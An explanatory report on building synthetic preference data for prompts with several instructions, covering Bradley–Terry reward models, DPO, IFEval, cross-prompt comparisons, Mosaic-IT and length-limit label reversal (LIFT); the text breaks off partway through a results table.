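# Synthetic multi-instruction preference data for instruction tuning and reward modelling

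## Preference pairs, reward models and prompts with several instructions

After its first training, a language model only continues text. Developers train it further to answer requests, and much of this training uses preference data, which records which of two replies to a prompt people prefer. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three basic steps. Developers first teach the model to follow requests (instruction tuning). They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any reply. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score well.

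Preference data seldom covers prompts with several constraints, which are instructions that limit the form or content of a reply, such as "at least 120 words". Paying people to write and judge such prompts is expensive, so researchers have made synthetic examples from pairs that people had already labelled. They recombine examples, add constraints that a short program can check, or obtain new replies, for instance by prompting a model with and without a constraint. The main doubt is whether the original human judgement still holds after the change.

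### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For example, suppose someone asks what to pack for a three-day hike and gets two replies, one of 180 words with a bulleted list and one of 90 words without a list. If an annotator prefers the first, it becomes $y_w$ and the second becomes $y_l$. The label does not record why the annotator preferred the first reply or how strongly.

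To turn many such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank players from the results of their matches. Every response has a score $r(x, y)$, and the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

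The margin, $M(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, is the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected reply's. The predicted probability that the chosen reply is preferred is 50% at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1 and 95% at a margin of 3.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula and explains where the randomness comes from: each reply has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two replies follows a logistic distribution. The formula is thus a convenient assumption about how people disagree, and assuming a normal distribution instead gives a slightly different model.

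The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the reply into a single number. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the model scores the long hiking reply 1.2 and the short one 0.7, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. With the scores swapped, the loss is 0.97, and training pushes harder to raise the long reply's score above the short one's.

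### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They start from the usual goal of the third step: find a model $\pi$ whose replies earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model. A number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible $\pi$ for a given reward has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

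$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible replies to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, though, and since both replies answer the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and $\rho(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a reply. The loss is then

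$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is again a margin. Each log ratio measures how much more probable the reply has become than it was under the reference model, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives an implicit reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that has doubled the probability of the long hiking reply and halved that of the short one has a margin of 0.14, so the implied probability that the long reply is preferred is 53%. Each training step raises the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones, with the most weight on pairs where the rejected reply has the higher implicit reward.

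### A constant that depends on the prompt

$Z(x)$ disappears because it depends only on the prompt. Adding any such quantity $f(x)$ to a reward function leaves every margin, and therefore every predicted preference, unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent, which is correct for ranking replies to one prompt. For example, if a reward model adds 10 points to every reply to prompts about hiking, comparing two replies to the same hiking prompt will not reveal it.

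The constant matters when we compare rewards across prompts. Let $x'$ be the hiking prompt with "Use at least 120 words" added at the end. To test whether the 180-word reply serves $x'$ better than it serves $x$, we could compare $r(x', y_w)$ with $r(x, y_w)$, but the difference includes $f(x') - f(x)$, which comparisons within single prompts do not constrain. A trained network's outputs may still be sensible because it shares its weights across prompts, but the loss does not ensure this.

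The difference between two margins, $M(x') - M(x)$, doesn't depend on the prompt-specific constants, because each constant cancels within its own margin. Determining the raw scores across prompts requires comparisons between responses to different prompts. According to Sun, Shen and Ton, such comparisons are possible in theory if the reward is a function of the prompt and response together.

### Where the human rankings come from

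*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the OpenAssistant dataset, a common source of human rankings. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, collected from more than 13,500 volunteers. Volunteers wrote nearly all the messages, including the assistant's replies, so the rankings mostly compare one person's writing with another's. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly why their reward models brought less uniform gains than those in earlier work, which were trained on rankings of a model's own outputs.

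For the ranking task, volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message. Several volunteers ranked each set independently, and the organisers merged their rankings using a voting rule called Tideman's ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the rule counts how many volunteers preferred one to the other. It then accepts the majority preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank A over B over C and a third ranks B over A over C, the rule first accepts A over C and B over C, with three votes each, and then A over B, with two. The merged order is A, B, C.

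Under the written guidelines, volunteers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, penalise poor formatting and superfluous detail, and not rank replies by length. A volunteer who followed them would have preferred the 180-word hiking reply for its content or readability, not its length. The pool of volunteers was narrow. Of 270 survey respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A small group of very active people supplied a large share of the data.

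*Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) turns these rankings into pairs by taking the first turn of each English conversation and using the rank 0 reply as chosen and the rank 1 reply as rejected. Ranks start at zero, so the "rejected" reply is the second-best one and may still be good.

### Two meanings of "multi-instruction"

A prompt can set several constraints on one reply, such as asking what to pack in at most 100 words, with a bulleted list and no commas. Sun, Cai and colleagues call this kind of prompt "multi-instruction". Every constraint applies to the same piece of text, and a change that satisfies one can break another. A prompt can also set several tasks, such as saying what to pack, translating the list into Spanish, and drafting a message asking a friend for a tent. Each task then has its own part of the answer, and a reader can judge the parts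 separately.

The two kinds mix in practice. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments by Mittal (2026) that combined constraints on form with tasks of growing difficulty. Compliance with the constraints fell by 2 to 21%. Adding a constraint on form also reduced one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Constraints can also depend on one another. ComplexBench, a test set that Kutomanov describes, distinguishes constraints that apply simultaneously from those that form a chain, apply only under a condition, or are nested.

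### Checking constraints with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test for the first kind of prompt. It contains 541 prompts and 25 types of verifiable constraint, meaning that a short program can check whether a reply complies. The types include word and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, bullet points, valid JSON, all-lowercase text and no commas.

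Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by appending one to three random constraints to a base request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

IFEval has two main metrics. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the replies satisfy. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reply satisfies every constraint. Suppose one prompt has three constraints and the reply satisfies two of them, while a second prompt has one constraint and the reply satisfies it. Instruction-level accuracy is then 3 out of 4, or 75%, and prompt-level accuracy is 1 out of 2, or 50%.

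Both metrics have a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a reply that passes after the program strips asterisks or removes the first or last line, so that an opening like "Sure, here it is:" does not cause a failure. However, it can also wrongly accept a reply that is slightly too long, because removing a line may bring it under the limit.

Programs are preferable to a language model as judge because they are more accurate. In experiments by Harada and colleagues, which Kutomanov summarises, models received ten IFEval constraints at once. A judge model credited 65.7% of the replies with meeting all ten, but a program found that 21.3% did.

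### Why many constraints are hard

Prompts with several constraints are harder to follow partly because each added constraint is another chance to fail. If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, it meets all $k$ with probability $p^k$. At 90% per constraint, it meets all the constraints 59% of the time in a prompt with five and 35% of the time in a prompt with ten. To meet all five 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 98% of the time.

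Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how far real models follow this pattern. She gave 15 models prompts with between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. The average success rate per constraint itself declined, by roughly 8% of its value with every constraint added. Joint success fell much faster:

| Measure | Result |
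|---|---|
| Success per constraint, with 8 in the prompt | 40.7% |
| All 8 met in the same reply | 5.7% |
| Point at which joint success drops below 50%, best model (GPT-5.5) | 7 constraints |
| The same point for 12 of the 15 models | 3 constraints or fewer |

Failures turned out to be nearly independent, with a mean correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. The exceptions mostly had a mechanical cause: a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count. (Multiplying 40.7% by itself eight times would give less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%. The averages pool strong models, which sometimes meet all eight, with weak ones that almost never do.)

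Some of her constraints are unusual, such as writing palindromic sentences or avoiding a given letter, so the thresholds would shift with an easier set. Compliance with structural constraints, such as sentence and paragraph counts, fell twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary constraints. On IFScale, a test that asks for up to 500 given words in a business report, the best of 20 models still included 68% of them, according to Kutomanov.

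Vasileva also tried remedies that need no training. Asking the model to plan first did not help. Letting it correct its own reply, or giving it five attempts, delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints. The remaining option is to try to make models more reliable on each constraint, most obviously through training data.

### What the human label leaves open

Once a constraint joins the hiking prompt, a program can check both replies. Four cases arise:

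| Added constraint | Chosen reply (180 words, list) | Rejected reply (90 words, no list) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 120 words | meets it | breaks it |
| At most 100 words | breaks it | meets it |
| At least 80 words | meets it | meets it |
| At most 100 words, with a bulleted list | meets only the second part | meets only the first part |

With "at least 120 words", the program and the annotator agree, and the case for the long reply is probably stronger than before. With "at least 80 words", the old label presumably carries over. With the limit of 100 words, the program and the annotator disagree. A person who asked for brevity may well want the short reply, but might still prefer a long, accurate reply to a short one that omits drinking water. In the last case, each reply breaks one constraint, so the program cannot rank them.

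The annotator's label cannot settle any of this, because the annotator compared the replies under $x$, which did not ask for a particular length. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label is evidence that $M(x)$ is positive, but a single label does not show how large $M(x)$ was, and it is not direct evidence about $M(x')$. Suppose, for illustration, that only the preferred reply breaks the limit and that this lowers its score by one point. A margin of 0.5 then becomes −0.5 and the order flips, while a margin of 3 becomes 2 and the order stays the same. Either outcome is possible for a pair made from the best reply and the runner-up.

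A program such as a word counter also differs from human annotators because it returns the same answer every time. The Bradley–Terry model derives its probabilities from disagreement among annotators. If researchers apply the model's loss to the program's results, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, because there is no human disagreement to limit the margin.

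## Recombining existing examples, 2023 to May 2024

Recombining existing examples changes the data less than adding a constraint to a prompt, which may make the old human label wrong. Each prompt and reply stays the same, and only the combinations are new. Contrast Instructions (September 2023) swaps replies between similar prompts to test reward models, and Mosaic-IT (May 2024) joins several prompts and their replies into one long training example, both without new annotation.

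### Matching each response to its own instruction

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether reward models detect changes in the meaning of a prompt. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the three-step training that Lambert describes.) Each item in the test, Contrast Instructions, contains two prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models ("cyan, magenta, and yellow"), and the other asks for those in additive models ("red, green, and blue"). Each reply correctly answers one of the prompts, so a reward model can tell which is better only by checking them against the prompt.

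Shen and colleagues built the items from four datasets of human preferences. They used SimCSE, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and kept pairs of prompts whose vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where identical sentences would score 1. The lower limit keeps the prompts similar, and the upper limit is meant to exclude prompts that mean the same thing.

Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the two prompts and $y_A$ and $y_B$ for their preferred replies. The test has two metrics:

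- Response consistency, $C_{\text{res}}$, is the share of items where $r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)$. The prompt is fixed and the replies compete.
- Instruction consistency, $C_{\text{ins}}$, is the share where $r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)$. The reply is fixed and the prompts compete.

Random guessing gives 50% on both. Each reward model started from LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and was trained on the dataset that supplied its test items. The human figures come from majority votes by three of the paper's authors on 100 random items.

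| Source dataset | Task | $C_{\text{res}}$, model | $C_{\text{res}}$, human | $C_{\text{ins}}$, model | $C_{\text{ins}}$, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | question answering | 50.1% | 81.0% | 48.2% | 82.1% |
| WMT | translation | 56.4% | 89.0% | 48.4% | 84.3% |
| Twitter | paraphrase | 60.1% | 83.0% | 48.5% | 81.2% |
| RealSumm | summarisation | 47.7% | 78.0% | 52.6% | 79.2% |
| Average | | 53.6% | 82.8% | 49.4% | 81.7% |

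On ordinary test pairs from the same datasets, these reward models scored the human-preferred reply higher 75.6% of the time. They could therefore pick the better reply fairly well while making little use of the difference between two similar prompts.

A simple model of the reward shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is mostly a term for the prompt plus a term for the general quality of the reply, $r(x,y) \approx f(x) + g(y)$. In $C_{\text{res}}$ the prompt term cancels, and the result depends on which of two good replies has the higher $g$. In $C_{\text{ins}}$ the reply term cancels, and the result depends on which prompt has the higher $f$. Both are close to coin flips. Shen and colleagues expected $C_{\text{ins}}$ to be the lower of the two, because the usual loss ranks replies and never prompts. (Researchers began to train reward models on prompt comparisons in 2025.)

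The labels in this test assume that a reply fits its own prompt better than it fits the similar one. The human results suggest that this is usually true. In the remaining 18% or so of items, either the annotators made a mistake or the label is doubtful. One of the paper's examples looks doubtful because the prompts are two tweets about EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked in a draft, and the reply to either would be a passable paraphrase of the other.

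### Remedies and their effect on the trained model

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that don't use the format of the test. The first, ConvexDA, changes the training data. It makes five variants of each pair of replies by replacing words with synonyms, maps the variants to points in a plane, and replaces the original pair with one at a corner of the group's outline, so the dataset doesn't grow. The second, RewardFusion, is applied when the reward model scores a reply. It averages the reply's own score with the scores of nearly identical training examples (similarity above 0.95), giving closer examples more weight.

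They also trained reward models on additional examples in the Contrast Instructions format, which they built from the training data.

| Reward model | Ordinary test pairs | $C_{\text{res}}$ | $C_{\text{ins}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| RewardFusion | 75.7% | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| ConvexDA | 75.8% | 56.5% | 53.7% |
| Both | 75.9% | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| Extra training on contrast examples | 76.6% | 64.2% | 62.9% |

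The contrast examples helped most, though Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the training matched the test. Even with that advantage, the model remained almost 20 points below the human figures. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by at most one point, so the usual test alone would not have shown the improvement.

They then trained two language models on StackExchange questions, one with a standard reward model and one with a more consistent reward model. Human raters judged the replies to 500 questions. Usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8% with the more consistent reward model, a statistically significant gain, while relevance and factuality barely changed. On MT-Bench, a set of questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for conversations of several turns. It is unclear which remedy produced the more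 consistent reward model, because the main text attributes it to contrast examples and the appendix attributes it to ConvexDA.

### Comparing replies across prompts

Contrast Instructions pairs two preferred replies. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, instead compared one prompt's chosen reply with another prompt's rejected reply, and they did so in training. DPO makes one comparison per preference pair. Their method, RPO, makes every possible comparison between the chosen and rejected replies in a batch, so 8 pairs give 64 comparisons. With $\rho$ as in the DPO loss, each comparison of chosen reply $i$ with rejected reply $j$ contributes

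$$-\log \sigma\Big(\omega_{ij}\,\beta\,\big[\log \rho(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \log \rho(x_j, y_{l,j})\big]\Big)$$

where the weight $\omega_{ij}$ is meant to be larger when the two prompts are closer in meaning.

The weights made a large difference. Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on dialogues and had GPT-4 compare its replies with the chosen replies in the dataset. The model's replies won 72.3% of the time after training with DPO, 68.4% with equally weighted RPO, and 78.5% with RPO weighted by similarity. On summarisation, the gain over DPO was only about one point.

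This approach has two weaknesses. The term $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO but not between different prompts. Yin and colleagues assume that similar prompts have similar values of $Z(x)$, and they list this as a limitation. The labels are also guesses, since nobody compared the two replies.

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected the missing judgements by asking crowdworkers and ChatGPT which of two replies answered its own prompt better. When one reply had won its original comparison and the other had lost, the annotators failed to prefer the winner in 48% of cases, preferring the loser in 19% and calling a tie in 28%. RPO's guesses may be this unreliable for unrelated prompts, which would help explain why equal weights did harm.

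New labels comparing replies to different prompts seem to be useful. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons, and it beat DPO by 4.2 points on summarisation with the same total number of comparisons. Sun and colleagues, in their study of Bradley–Terry models, also got better reward models from cross-prompt labels than from same-prompt labels, especially when the replies to each prompt were similar in quality. However, cross-prompt labels require the additional annotation that recombination was supposed to avoid.

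### Joining examples for supervised tuning

*Mosaic-IT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recombined ordinary instruction-tuning data, in which each prompt has a single reply to imitate. Its program picks up to ten examples at random, numbers the prompts and joins them into one, then joins the replies in the same way. The combined prompt contains several separate tasks, such as saying what to pack for a hike, explaining how to boil an egg and naming the capital of Peru.

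Simple joining always has the model answer in the same order and style, so Li and colleagues added rules that apply to the whole prompt. The program can carry these out by rearranging or wrapping the existing replies:

| Strategy | Instruction for the whole prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | none: answer the tasks in order | 1.261 |
| Format | use a given numbering style and put given brackets or labels around each answer | 1.284 |
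| Permute | also answer in a given order, for example by the length of the tasks | 1.334 |
| Maskout | also skip some tasks, for example the odd-numbered ones | 1.376 |
| Permute and Maskout mixed (default) | either of the two above | 1.349 |

A language model compared the responses to 218 test prompts. The score is wins minus losses, divided by 218, plus 1, so a score of 1 means parity with ordinary tuning. These results are for Mistral-7B, where the default version had 123 wins, 48 ties and 47 losses. Human evaluators compared the two models on 100 prompts and preferred Mosaic-IT on 68 and ordinary tuning on 29.

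The gains were smaller for other models. With two Llama 2 models and three datasets, the scores ranged from 1.046 to 1.197. Prompt-level accuracy on IFEval rose by 0.4 to 10 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Li and colleagues tested. IFEval sets several constraints on one reply, whereas the training tasks were separate. The instructions about format and order may explain the improvement by teaching the models to follow such constraints more closely. However, Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 5.26 to 4.69 on one dataset and from 4.70 to 4.32 on another.

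The number of joined examples strongly affected the score. Joining at most two gave 0.989, which was no gain, but the score rose to 1.142 with at most four and 1.376 with at most twelve. Always joining ten, as far as the length limit allowed, gave only 0.982. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model seeing too few short examples, while most tests use single prompts. The best result, 1.431, came from a distribution that favoured long combinations but kept some short ones.

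Joining examples also makes training faster, because the same text fits into fewer examples and the model needs fewer updates. Ordinary tuning of Mistral-7B took 827 minutes on four A100 graphics cards. The default Mosaic-IT took 202 minutes (76% less), and Mosaic-IT with the best distribution took 133 minutes (84% less).

Part of Mosaic-IT's improvement could come from less memorisation, so it isn't clear how much comes from practice with several tasks. In ordinary tuning, the model sees identical examples on every pass through the data, and the loss falls in steps at the start of each pass, which suggests memorisation. Mosaic-IT makes new combinations for each pass, and its loss falls smoothly.

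Mosaic-IT's data has no preference labels. Training raises the probability of the joined reply, but there is no rejected reply whose probability it could lower. A model can learn from this data to answer several tasks in one reply, but it can't learn which of two such replies people would prefer.

### Joining whole preference pairs

The same procedure could work on preference pairs. A brief search found no published preference data built this way, and the derivation below is this report's own.

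For example, one preference pair might be about packing for a hike and another about boiling an egg. Joining their prompts gives one prompt with two tasks. Each task has a chosen reply (W) and a rejected reply (L), so there are four joined replies: WW, WL, LW and LL, where the first letter refers to the hike and the second to the egg.

If people judge the tasks separately, so that improving one answer without changing the other always improves the whole response, the original labels determine five of the six possible comparisons. WW beats the other three, and both WL and LW beat LL. The labels don't determine whether WL, with a good hiking answer and a bad egg answer, beats LW, which has the reverse.

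With $k$ pairs there are $2^k$ joined replies and $2^k(2^k-1)/2$ comparisons between them. The labels settle a comparison if one joined reply is at least as good as the other on every task and better on at least one. For each task, the better and worse joined replies can then contain W and W, L and L, or W and L, respectively, which gives $3^k$ combinations. The two joined replies are identical in $2^k$ of these, so $3^k - 2^k$ comparisons are settled.

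| Joined pairs | Joined replies | Comparisons | Settled by the labels | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 65 | 54% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |

The settled comparisons contain no new human judgement. WW against WL is the original egg comparison with the same hiking answer added to both replies. A reward model could still learn from it, such as how to find the weaker part of a long reply. Any mistake in the original label would carry over.

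To see what the unsettled comparison depends on, suppose that the score of a joined reply is the sum of the scores of its parts. The gap between WL and LW is then

$$\big[r(x_1,y_{w,1}) + r(x_2,y_{l,2})\big] - \big[r(x_1,y_{l,1}) + r(x_2,y_{w,2})\big] = M(x_1) - M(x_2)$$

The joined reply with the good answer to the task with the larger margin should win. If the margins are 2 for the hike and 0.5 for the egg, WL beats LW with a probability of 82%. Ordinary labels don't include margins, so they aren't enough to rank the two replies. Counting good answers doesn't help either, because each reply has one.

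Cross-prompt labels like those Bansal and colleagues collected would sometimes be enough to show which pair has the larger margin. If annotators find the chosen hiking reply better than the chosen egg reply, and the rejected hiking reply worse than the rejected egg reply, the hiking pair has the larger margin and WL should win. If they prefer the hiking reply in both comparisons, the labels don't show which margin is larger.

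The method assumes that people judge the tasks separately. That is plausible when one task is about a hike and the other about an egg, but less plausible if the second task is to translate the hike's packing list, since a bad list would also spoil the translation. A 150-word limit on the whole reply would also break the assumption, because two chosen replies together might exceed it while a chosen and a rejected reply stay within it. The method doesn't work at all when the constraints apply to one piece of text, because there are no separate parts to join.

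## Adding a length limit and reversing the label, June 2024

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a preprint by researchers at Meta and New York University, introduced Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), which adds a word limit to the prompt of an existing preference pair. If the chosen reply exceeds the limit and the rejected reply does not, LIFT swaps their labels. This produces preference data for constraints that apply to one piece of text, which joining whole examples does not. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title at a conference.

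### Why the prompt should state a length

Annotators tend to favour longer replies, so models trained on their preferences learn to write more. But according to the preprint, longer replies are more likely to contain errors, which annotators may miss.

Other researchers had tried to correct for this by penalising length in training or by adjusting test scores. Yuan and colleagues object that the training methods assume every prompt has a best length. A request for information about Coco Gauff, the tennis player, could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. They therefore put the desired length in the prompt.

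People may also have good reasons to like longer replies. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence usually gets a higher rating than a short, vague one.

### The algorithm

LIFT handles each preference pair as follows:

1. Drop the pair if the two replies differ by fewer than 10 words.
2. Make one example with a limit that both replies meet: the length of the longer reply plus 10 words. Keep the annotators' label.
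3. Make another example with a limit drawn at random from between the two lengths. Only the shorter reply meets this limit, so it becomes the chosen reply, whatever the annotators preferred.

The limit goes in front of the original prompt, always in the same words: "Answer the following instruction using 120 words or less." Step 3 reverses the label only if the annotators chose the longer reply. For the hiking replies, with 120 as the random limit, the results are:

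| Annotators chose | Added limit | Chosen reply in the new example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 words | 190 words | 180 words | kept |
| 180 words | 120 words | 90 words | reversed |
| 90 words | 190 words | 90 words | kept |
| 90 words | 120 words | 90 words | kept |

The 190-word examples depend on the assumption that a limit neither reply breaks doesn't change which reply is preferred. That is fairly safe, though a user who mentions a limit may care more about brevity. The reversed example depends on a stronger assumption, that breaking the limit outweighs any advantage in quality, which may be wrong when the original margin is large.

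The 190-word examples also train the model to use the number. The shorter reply wins whenever the limit falls between the two lengths, so a model trained only on such examples could learn to prefer short replies whenever a prompt mentions a word limit. When the annotators chose the long reply, LIFT produces two examples with the same replies and opposite labels, whose prompts differ only in the number. If the annotators chose the short reply, both examples have the same label, so the model can get them right without using the number.

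### A mismatch in the counts

Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 pairs of best-ranked and second-ranked replies from OpenAssistant. They dropped 223 pairs whose two replies were similar in length. They made two examples from each of the remaining 2,977 pairs, for a total of 5,954.

According to the preprint, the chosen reply was longer in 1,894 of the remaining pairs and shorter in 1,083. The algorithm should therefore have reversed 1,894 labels, but the preprint reports 1,083 reversals. The conference version repeats all three figures in an appendix.

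The mistake is probably in the number of reversals. If the count of 1,894 longer chosen replies is right, annotators preferred the longer reply in 64% of the remaining pairs. That fits the tendency that motivated the method and suggests that OpenAssistant's instruction not to rank by length had limited effect. The paper may instead have swapped the counts of longer and shorter chosen replies. Reversed examples make up 32% of the new data if the algorithm ran as described on the stated pairs, and 18% if the reported number of reversals is right.

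### Tests with a word limit

To test LIFT, Yuan and colleagues added word limits to two existing benchmarks, creating AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI ("LI" stands for "length-instructed"). AlpacaEval-LI has 802 general requests, and MT-Bench-LI has 240 prompts, made by giving each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions three different limits. To set the limits, they gave the original prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large and used the length of the shortest reply. The tested model's reply is compared with that shortest reply, which always meets the limit.

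The violation rate is the share of replies that exceed the limit. For the win rate, a reply that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, GPT-4 compares it with the opponent's reply using the original prompt, without the limit.

Leading models of the time often exceeded the length limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49.3% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37.0%, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct did so on only 7.0%. *LIFEBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark, found that language models still struggle with explicit length instructions.

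Yuan and colleagues then trained four Llama models. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen replies and then applied DPO, using either the 3,200 original pairs alone or those plus the 5,954 new ones. For one model they also tried R-DPO, which changes the DPO loss to penalise length. The last column below divides the win rate on AlpacaEval-LI by the share of replies within the limit, to estimate how often a reply won if it wasn't disqualified.

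| Model and training | AlpacaEval-LI violations | AlpacaEval-LI wins | MT-Bench-LI violations | MT-Bench-LI wins | AlpacaEval-LI wins within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 60.8% | 5.0% | 13% |
| Llama 2 70B, R-DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 39.4% | 8.5% | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B, LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 24.2% | 10.8% | 12% |
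| Llama 2 70B Chat, LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 50.8% | 7.7% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 13.8% | 12.9% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 10.8% | 26.3% | 26% |

LIFT greatly reduced length violations, especially in the models that had no earlier instruction tuning. Most of the increase in wins came from having fewer replies disqualified. Among replies within the limit, the win rate rose slightly for the Llama 2 models and stayed about the same for the Llama 3 models. This comparison is rough because each model stayed within the limit on a different set of prompts, but it shows no sign that LIFT made the replies worse.

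R-DPO applies the same length penalty whether or not the prompt contains a limit. It shortened the average reply on AlpacaEval-LI from 216 to 178 words, but 45% of the replies were still too long. After LIFT training, Llama 3 8B Instruct's average reply grew from 143 to 161 words while violations fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, so the model must have been adjusting its length to the limit rather than just shortening its replies.

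The comparison with rejected replies was essential to keeping replies within the limit. After imitation training alone, on chosen replies from data with length limits, the two Llama 2 models still exceeded the limit 46.7% and 50.5% of the time. DPO, which also uses good replies that were rejected for being too long, reduced these rates to 7.1% and 2.7%.

### Limits unlike those in training

Most limits in the training data were between 50 and 300 words. Yuan and colleagues progressively tightened the AlpacaEval-LI limits to a tenth of their original size, which put nearly all of them below 50 words. The violation rate of the Llama 2 70B model rose to almost 100% when it was trained with ordinary DPO, but stayed below 10% when it was trained with LIFT.

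The conference version adds tests on IFEval, which contains 22 upper limits on words and 22 on sentences, in varied wording. For Llama 3 8B, LIFT cut violations of the word limits from 63.6% to 16.7% and of the sentence limits from 48.5% to 22.7%, although its training data contained only word limits in a fixed wording. The reductions were smaller for the Instruct model, from 31.8% to 25.8% for word limits and from 13.6% to 9.1% for sentence limits.

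LIFT also reduced the Instruct model's violations of minimum lengths, from 19.8% to 3.2% on AlpacaEval prompts that asked for "at least" a given number of words. With a minimum, the shorter reply can break the limit, so by the same logic, the label would be reversed when the annotators chose that reply.

A further test used school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with limits from a tenth to nine tenths of the reference solution's length. The LIFT version of the Instruct model never exceeded them. Yuan and colleagues report only the violations, not how many answers were correct. The shortest limits leave little room for working, so a model could meet them and still get the problem wrong.

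### Scores without a word limit

Yuan and colleagues ran the standard versions of both benchmarks to check whether reversal had taught the models to prefer worse replies in general. If it had, their scores on ordinary prompts should fall. AlpacaEval reports an ordinary win rate and a length-controlled one, which uses a statistical model to remove the estimated effect of length on the judge's choices. In each cell below, the first figure is for DPO and the second is for LIFT.

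| Model | AlpacaEval wins | Length-controlled wins | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.6% → 9.9% | 13.1% → 15.4% | 7.45 → 7.54 |
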